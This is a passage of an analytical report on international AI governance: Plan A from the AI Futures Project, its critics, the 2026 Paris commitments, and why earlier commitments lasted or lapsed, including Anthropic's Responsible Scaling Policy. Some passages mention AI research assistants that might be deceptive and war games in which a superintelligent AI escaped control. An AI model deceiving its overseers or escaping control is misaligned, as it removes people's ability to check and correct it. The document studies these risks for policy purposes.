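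Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the plan's principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to buy time by prohibiting a runaway acceleration in which AI automates its own development. The second is total transparency about research. Companies would publish what happens in their training data centres but keep customers' conversations private. The third is to spread AI widely enough that no company or country has a monopoly. Transparency helps with this because rivals can learn from what the leaders publish.

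The fourth principle, reversibility, covers what happens if a country withdraws. If the agreement lasted five years, the world would have far more chips by the end. A country that then left could race towards superintelligence with perhaps 10 or 100 times the computing power it would have had if it had never signed. Under Plan A, if the agreement broke down, the parties would therefore destroy the chips added since it began. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each might build its new data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that its rival could destroy them without attacking its territory.

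This arrangement addresses open withdrawal, which is a faster danger than secret cheating. Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A government that openly expelled the inspectors and used its declared chips might need a year or less, given that the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if there is no deal. An assessor should therefore examine Plan A's rules for withdrawal at least as closely as its inspections.

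Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, so there would be no world regulator. Over a year or two, the countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply would join a group called the Consortium. Kokotajlo compares this to the contacts between the American and Soviet governments during the Second World War, when hundreds of officials who distrusted each other were in constant touch. Continuing contact of this kind is more realistic than a treaty that needs no further work once it is signed, but it means that Plan A leaves many decisions about the ceiling to future negotiators.

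Verification looks cheap compared with what it would protect. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those figures don't include what companies would lose by publishing their research, which for some is probably the larger cost.

### Why the authors don't want to go more slowly

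Plan A does not call for the longest possible delay, even though it holds that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its main reason is that the agreement probably would not last. Arms-control agreements often break down within a few decades, and if this one collapsed before the alignment problem was solved, the race would start again.

The hidden chips also become more dangerous over time. At the start, the declared 98.5% is about 66 times the hidden 1.5%. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after six years the hidden chips could do roughly what all the declared ones could do at the start. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade depends partly on its attempt to slow improvements in algorithms and get most progress from adding chips under supervision. If that failed, the safe period would be shorter.

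Better technology would also eventually let a university laboratory do dangerous training. The two governments could then verify little, because anyone might have the necessary equipment in a basement. Alexander adds that delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He accepts that this concern allows a longer delay than the others do.

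Together these arguments support a delay of a decade or two, but each depends on a forecast. Someone who expects the agreement to hold for 50 years, or algorithms to improve slowly, could accept the reasoning and still choose a later date.

Other critics think that any delay is wasted. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi's compilation of objections, Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos safe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan A advances quickly to expert-level AI and pauses only there. This is a good reply, because researchers would then have the dangerous kind of system to study and a great many AIs to help them, though it assumes that those AIs would help honestly.

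### Whether China and the United States would sign

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side, and that they will refuse this deal as long as they hold both views. They might change their minds if incidents like the attack on Hugging Face convinced them of the danger, or if they concluded that the American advantage in chips would keep them behind, because an enforced tie would then look better than a defeat.

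This argument depends on China being behind, as one author concedes in the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*. If China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more. Each country would want a deal when it was losing, so there may be no moment when both want one for reasons of relative position. Fear of a shared catastrophe is a better basis because it gives both a reason to sign at the same time, but it requires leaders to believe the catastrophe is a real risk.

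Two critics quoted by thezvi expect China to accept equality with the United States but never a text that confirms American superiority, and one of them adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both claims are right, no wording would satisfy both countries. thezvi agrees that finding terms would be difficult, but points out that peace agreements often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day the parties signed. This observation covers only successful negotiations, so it doesn't show how often negotiations fail.

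Kokotajlo suspects that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal, because a leading country tends to think things are going well. Besides loss of control, he warns Americans that a company or president in command of superintelligence could end American democracy, and that other nuclear powers might start a war rather than wait for it to be built. Somebody who rejects one of these arguments may still accept another. The arguments are least persuasive to the few people who expect to command superintelligence themselves, and those people would be negotiating the deal.

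Smuggled chips could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the chips in China are, it can't prove it has declared them all, and American negotiators will assume the missing ones are in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes the arrangements for withdrawal. He objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient land rather than as countries with their own interests. He also doubts that data centres built to be easy to destroy would make anyone safer, because they would be valuable and exposed, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack. In a crisis, a government might strike first because it expected to lose its own sites, or a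 false alarm might lead to the sites being destroyed.

Plan A answers that a breakdown would do more harm each year, because both economies come to depend on the data centres they would lose. That should make leaders more careful in a slow dispute, but it might make them act faster in a crisis that lasts an hour, since they would have more to lose by waiting. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on a delay between an accusation and any destruction. But the delay would have to be shorter than the time a cheating country would need to do serious damage, and nobody yet knows how long that is.

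Friedman still thinks some cooperation with China is possible, such as notifying each other of certain activities, inspecting declared civilian data centres, testing jointly for particular catastrophic abilities and setting up crisis hotlines. A government could accept most of these without believing in superintelligence.

Other people object to the whole approach because of the power it gives governments. Ramez Naam, quoted by thezvi, accepts that the proposals are meant to prevent authoritarianism but thinks they would lead to it, and that they violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. thezvi replies that it is hyperbole to equate limits on computing power with the worst governments of the 20th century, and that without major intervention everyone will probably die. Whether giving governments this power is acceptable depends largely on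 how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, thinks the critics overlook how much superintelligence could itself concentrate power. He would still side with them if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he doesn't know which is right.

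### What happens if people explain the evidence away

The last gate in Plan A opens when people are confident that they have solved alignment, but nobody has a way to test whether they have. The AIs doing the research might be mistaken or deceptive, and the people reading it would have waited years for good news, which could make them too ready to accept it.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He thinks the research, if done honestly, would probably show that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He also thinks people would be unlikely to listen and would probably settle on a wrong answer that let them continue.

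Some evidence from war games supports his fear. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 of them, with participants playing governments and companies. Kokotajlo reports that the players quite often agreed on a worldwide shutdown, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. The games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, but many ministers would understand the situation less well than the players did.

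Buterin suggests that people who doubt the danger and people who fear it agree in advance on what would count as serious evidence. They could list events, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic, and promise to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred within a certain period. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have often passed supposed red lines almost without comment.

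An agreement can partly address that problem. In Plan A the ceiling stays where it is unless both countries raise it, so a government that wants to ignore a warning needs the other's consent. This is a much better default than letting development continue until somebody proves it is dangerous. It fails if both governments want to continue, as they might after several years of enormous economic growth. A third party with access to the published research could object in public, but the accounts of Plan A don't describe any power it would have to stop the two governments.

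### Whether a longer halt would be better

One of several alternatives to Plan A, called Plan S, would shut down all development of new models. The AI Futures Project considers it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A", but prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to be unstable and hard to get support for. A deal that produces new medicines and a growing income for everyone gives people a reason to defend it, whereas under a shutdown they would have to give up those benefits to avoid a danger they can't see.

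Soares prefers the shutdown, but he doesn't regard Plan A as wasted effort. If Plan A's research produced frightening evidence and leaders heeded it, they could switch to Plan S with the inspectors and chip counts already in place. To that extent, the two camps need the same first stages and could put off their disagreement until the pause.

Under a shutdown (Plan S), a secret project with hidden chips catches up with the rest of the world and then overtakes it, because declared AI has stopped improving. Under Plan A, declared AI keeps improving, so the secret project falls further behind. Supporters of a longer halt can answer that the parties should also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, since new factories are hard to hide. That would make the halt last longer, but it would also badly damage an industry on which much else depends, and governments would presumably demand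 very strong evidence first.

The two camps also disagree about whether AI research should be secret. In the discussion of the scenario, one critic wanted secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons, with China and the United States each placing officials in the other's laboratories. He argued that a much more efficient algorithm, once published, could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though it was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly knew of such an algorithm, either could run it without telling the other.

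Secrecy would therefore help only if the governments trusted each other more than Plan A assumes. But Plan A's second principle, publishing research, conflicts with its fourth, keeping progress reversible. If the deal fails, the parties can destroy chips, but they can't undo the publication of an algorithm. A country that left after ten years would therefore know much more than when it signed, even if some of its chips were destroyed.

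### The authors' own odds

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of the chance of adoption. Overall, he doesn't expect people to solve the problem in time.

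A proposal with a 10% chance of adoption may still be worth preparing if the alternatives are worse and the preparation takes few resources. The odds may also change. Kokotajlo observes that the American government went from opposing almost all AI regulation to forcing a model offline within a short time. Parts of the plan may also be useful on their own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that verification and strong transparency would achieve quite a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly.

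Plan A is harder to assess as a plan because it is written as a story. Richard Ngo, who helped to improve it, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there to make the scenario realistic. Its supplement separates the two, and is the place to start for anyone who wants to turn Plan A into policy. For example, the American president in the story makes only good decisions, which the story needs but a government can't adopt as a task.

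Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. A government could adopt that rule without a treaty, but it would have to accept that its companies might lose some of their lead before China had promised anything.

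### What governments had done by late 2026

The Group of Seven wealthy democracies discussed AI with the heads of several AI companies in France in June. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere said of the meeting, "I think the consensus was we need something". Days earlier, the United States had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. President Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the measure "strictly nationalist". The ban showed America's allies that their access to frontier AI could end overnight, which gives them reason both to seek an agreement and to invest in alternatives. Macron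 said France would invest more in its own AI industry so that it would not be left behind if cooperation broke down.

September brought the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and on 9 November, about 50 participants met in Paris and online. They included heads of state or government from eight countries, among them Britain, Canada and Japan, as well as the American treasury secretary and executives of seven companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text that came out of the meeting, the Paris Call for the safety of AI. It contains promises on three subjects:

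- *Evaluation.* Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for assessing the most advanced models, including the risk of losing control of them. They will use the existing international network of government testers, and publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
- *Incidents.* The signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents. They will also study whether to create a special mechanism for cooperation. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
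- *Responsibility.* Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and make sure that they can shut the models down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

In NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron described these as commitments he had secured "from everyone". They are more specific than the Seoul declaration. The public repository is especially useful because anyone could see which companies' models were missing. The evaluation work can build on an existing network, so it can begin before any new institution is set up.

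The French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The lack of a timetable makes it weaker in that respect than the promise sixteen companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. The French presidency said the text was the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That may be correct for this particular aim, but companies had made joint safety promises to governments before. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might take different approaches to monitoring models, which is reasonable but reduces what the common framework can require. The lists of participants don't mention China. However, China belongs to the G20, and Britain intends to give AI a prominent place when it chairs the group in 2027, so some of the Paris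 promises could be put to the Chinese government then.

The dialogue between the United States and China, by contrast, includes the two countries on which Plan A and the draft treaty depend, but it involves few tasks. The proposed channel for serious incidents and the unwritten understanding on military decisions are closer to the measures on Friedman's list than to anything in Plan A, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect a data centre.

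The United Nations has wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the risks and benefits of AI every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel could help with the problem Soares raises, because governments would find a warning harder to dismiss if experts from many countries had agreed on it. But it has no right to examine a company's models, so it must rely on what others disclose.

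China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang said it would coordinate rules and help keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. That aim appeals to states that fear exclusion, as does Plan A's third principle. But the proposal included no inspections, and an organization that China founded and hosts would need real independence before American officials accepted its findings about Chinese companies.

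### Which first steps exist

| Proposal | What its first stage needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National rules for frontier models | Partly there, for example in the EU and California, but no international body certifies them |
| *A Narrow Path* | National prohibitions on developing superintelligence | Missing in both the United States and China |
| Draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Talks, but no coalition and no limits on training |
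| Plan A | A US–China deal and a joint count of chips | Talks, but no deal and no joint count |

Belfield's proposal is furthest along because its first step is national and resembles what some governments were doing anyway. For the same reason, its progress is weak evidence about whether states will accept limits that require them to give something up. The Paris text could provide a common testing method, which his proposed agency would also need. Nobody has yet made a country's access to chips depend on the quality of its rules.

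The other three depend on decisions by Washington and Beijing, which would have to hold talks before they could make a deal. As a modest next step, each government could find out how many advanced AI chips are on its own territory and who owns them. This requires no trust or treaty, and it would help even a government that only wanted to stop smuggling. If the two later exchanged their lists, each could pick one data centre from the other's list and ask to count its chips.

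## What has happened to plans after they were adopted

Nobody has carried out any of these international proposals in full. But companies and governments have adopted other plans for AI since 2023, and some have already been weakened or ended. Agreements on chemicals and nuclear weapons have much longer records. Six features might help a plan last: legal force, a specific deadline, a named owner, an outside check, a procedure for revision, and commitments that don't depend on what competitors do.

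A plan can last in the sense that its text stays in force, or in the sense that the parties do what it requires. The text can stay in force indefinitely even if nobody complies with it.

### Promises to the White House in 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments had no deadlines, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

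*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

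The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises were closer to what it already did.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
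|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the 17% is consistent with its other numbers. The commitment has three indicators. Eleven companies met none of them and no company met all three, so the average can't be higher than 21%.

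All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with its testing institute. Vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta, for example, got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

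A low score may only mean that a company published little. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments, and publishing too much detail about security could help a thief. A high score also doesn't prove that the promises changed anything, because nobody recorded what the companies would have done without them. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, listing what they did to fulfil each one. The report would take little effort and would show whether they had done anything new.

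### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had until the French summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Of the other thirteen, seven published something in time: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Several did so in the week before the deadline.

Of the remaining six, IBM summarized its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists neither among the published frameworks. The other four, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had published no framework.

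The deadline evidently prompted some companies to act, but those that missed it faced no penalty and seem to have felt little pressure afterwards. None of the six original signatories that missed it had a framework by December 2025. Magic and NVIDIA, which joined the commitments later, do have frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included them in its total of twelve that month. The most recent count, from early 2026, is also twelve and appears in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

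The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organization, graded the sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published a document, because the Midas Project also judged the content. xAI had published only a draft, which it said it would finish within three months but did not finish until August 2025.

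The deadline required only that companies produce documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the commitments in the twelve frameworks so vague that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept them.

Legal deadlines seem to have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, though it describes the frameworks as still having "weak teeth". Legislators can also move these deadlines, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk duties.

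### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, had legal force. It assigned tasks to specific agencies and set deadlines of less than a year for many of those tasks. It also required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. A year later, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then, more than a hundred.

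Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports from the companies but had not finished it.

The most durable result of the order was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in the days after it. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission in June 2025, but kept it as the government's contact for testing frontier models. Abolishing a body with staff, expertise and agreements with companies takes more effort than revoking an order, and a new government may find a use for it.

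The voluntary commitments of 2023, though unenforceable, also survived the revocation of the binding order, as Wang and colleagues point out. They required so little that nobody had much reason to cancel them, so their survival is little evidence of their strength.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a capability threshold before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

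Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, and turned many of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it has to delay work in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

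- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their precautions and delay if necessary.

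Neither rule applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is probably when pausing would be hardest. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) argues that the old policy partly worked. The policy pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to have such frameworks.

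But the thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic took precautions in these cases, but it could hardly persuade other companies or governments to act on evidence that left its own staff unsure.

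It had also hoped that governments would act by the time the required safeguards became too difficult for one company, but the American government had moved towards competitiveness instead. One such safeguard is security against the most capable state attackers, which a RAND report describes as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

The main argument is that if Anthropic paused while its competitors continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

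#### The critics' reply

Critics object mainly to how Anthropic had presented the old policy, and less to the new one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". In one public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger dismissed a sceptic, insisting that the conditions for a pause were very clear. People relied on such statements when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise.

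Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. In the discussion of that piece, he adds that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. Hubinger now says the policy did make the lines clear, even though Anthropic could move them. He also thinks people should put less weight on such policies, because their success depended on regulation that now looks very unlikely.

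The old policy supports each side on a different point. It did contain an escape clause, but the wording, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic may cross a threshold first, a substantial change that a reader of the old policy would not have expected.

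On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing aims of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on those risks for Opus 4.6, and it now publishes regular risk reports. Still, a company that changes a threshold just as its models approach it can't expect outsiders to assume it had good reasons.

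An earlier episode was similar but much smaller. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and the new version of its policy extended the limit to six months. The company said it made this change because the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which is a good reason. Without the disclosure, outsiders would probably never have known about the delay.

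Williams and Freund first criticised the revision but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the pledge and explaining why was better than pausing and falling behind, or keeping the pledge and using the escape clause when the time came. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

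#### Who could change the policy

The revision followed Anthropic's rules, which let its board change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The Seoul commitments also let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, according to the text quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Anthropic could therefore arguably drop its pledge without breaking its word to governments, despite what it had promised at Seoul about models that are too risky.

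Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. For example, the Trust can now ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened it. Fully unredacted reports previously went to all staff with regular clearance, but now they only have to go to at least 200 employees.

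Such frequent revision is reasonable when the science changes this quickly. But the company that the policy restrains can tighten or loosen it by the same procedure, without notice. The new commitments also depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions apply. Conditional commitments therefore need someone who can check what the other companies are doing.

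### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Within five years, the parties had agreed that these countries would stop producing and using CFCs almost entirely by 1996. Several parts of the design made this possible:

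- *Adjustment.* The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. They first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party about six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.
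- *Scientific panels.* At least every four years, experts report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the available substitutes. Governments therefore learn both whether the limits are strict enough and whether industry could meet stricter ones.
- *Grace periods.* Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to meet the original limits.
- *A fund.* Since 1991, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion towards the extra cost of the switch in developing countries. Both groups have equal representation on the committee that runs the fund.

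The protocol depended on what competitors did. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. The protocol bound most competitors at the same time, whereas Anthropic's old pledge bound one company in the hope that others would follow.

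Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Countries have not always complied. Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, so the other parties agreed to a later schedule and foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC plants, which ended production in 2000. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, which suggested secret production. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the discovery became public.

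CFCs differ from frontier AI in several ways. Companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, was well placed to do so, but no harmless substitute can do everything a dangerous frontier model can. A country also gained no military advantage by producing more CFCs than its neighbours. Scientists can detect secret CFC production from thousands of kilometres away by measuring the air, but they have no comparable way to detect a secret training run. Even with air measurements, discovering the secret CFC production took about six years.

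The adjustment procedure is also slow for AI. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it almost triples in the six months between notice of a vote and the date the vote takes effect, and the parties usually meet only once a year. A treaty on AI could copy the principle with shorter periods, so that a special majority could tighten a threshold within weeks. The hard part would be persuading the United States and China to accept a vote they might lose.

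### Well-verified agreements that ended

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, counted under agreed rules. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. By early 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline. In the last full data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads.

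Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said that Russia would respect the limits. Without inspections or data, American officials became less certain whether it was doing so. In early 2025, they reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for part of the previous year, but they could no longer determine whether it had.

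The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two presidents used it in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Verification had shown that both sides kept to the limits, but a new treaty also required both to want one.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed sooner. Iran accepted strict limits on its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The limits lengthened the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored key sites continuously and had a procedure to settle disputes about access to other sites within 24 days. Its inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

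President Trump still withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region, and that important limits would expire after 10 or 15 years. Better inspections could not have met these objections, which concerned what the deal left out. The deal was also a political agreement that the US Senate had never ratified, so the president could leave it on his own.

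The Iran nuclear deal had rules for cheating by Iran but not for withdrawal by the United States. If Iran broke the deal, any other participant could start a process to restore United Nations sanctions, and no country could veto it. Iran had no comparable way to penalize the United States for leaving. European governments created a payment channel to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the US withdrawal, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN sanctions returned that September.

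These agreements are closer to Plan A and the draft treaty on superintelligence than the Montreal Protocol is, since they involved rivals and weapons. But inspectors knew what to look for, because missiles are large and everyone agrees that uranium enriched to 90% is suitable for a bomb. Nobody knows what equivalent figure would mark an AI model as dangerous. New START could also keep the same limits for 15 years, whereas a limit on training would have to fall as algorithms improve. In Iran's case, much stronger countries restrained a weaker one, but an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the strongest countries.

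### Comparing the features

| Case | Legal force | Deadline | Named owner | Outside check | Revision procedure | Holds whatever competitors do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by collective vote | No | In force and stricter |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | Limited, with one extension | No | Limits largely kept, then expired |
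| Iran deal | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Kept until the US left |
| 2023 executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, by the president alone | Yes | Revoked in under 15 months |
| White House commitments | No | No | Only the companies | No | No | Yes | Not withdrawn, average score 53% |
| Seoul commitments | No | Yes | Only the companies | No official one | Yes, with published reasons | Yes | Ten of the original sixteen published frameworks |
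| Anthropic's policy | No | Some | Yes | Little | Yes, by its own board | No, it had an escape clause | In force, but without the pledge to pause |

No feature separates the successes from the failures. The executive order had legal force, deadlines and assigned responsibilities, and it was revoked in a single day. New START and the Iran deal had the most intrusive inspections, and both ended. The promises that didn't depend on what competitors did were all either modest or short-lived, even though such independence seems like a strength, and the Montreal Protocol did best without it.

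The most promising explanation is who controls revision and exit. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decide together, and a country that left would face trade restrictions. One president could end the executive order, one government could leave the Iran deal, and one company's board could rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy. This explanation is plausible, but the table can't prove it, because six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways and there are only seven cases. The features also tend to occur together, since governments that are serious enough to sign a treaty usually add deadlines and inspections. The cases were not a random sample, so a different selection might suggest a different explanation.

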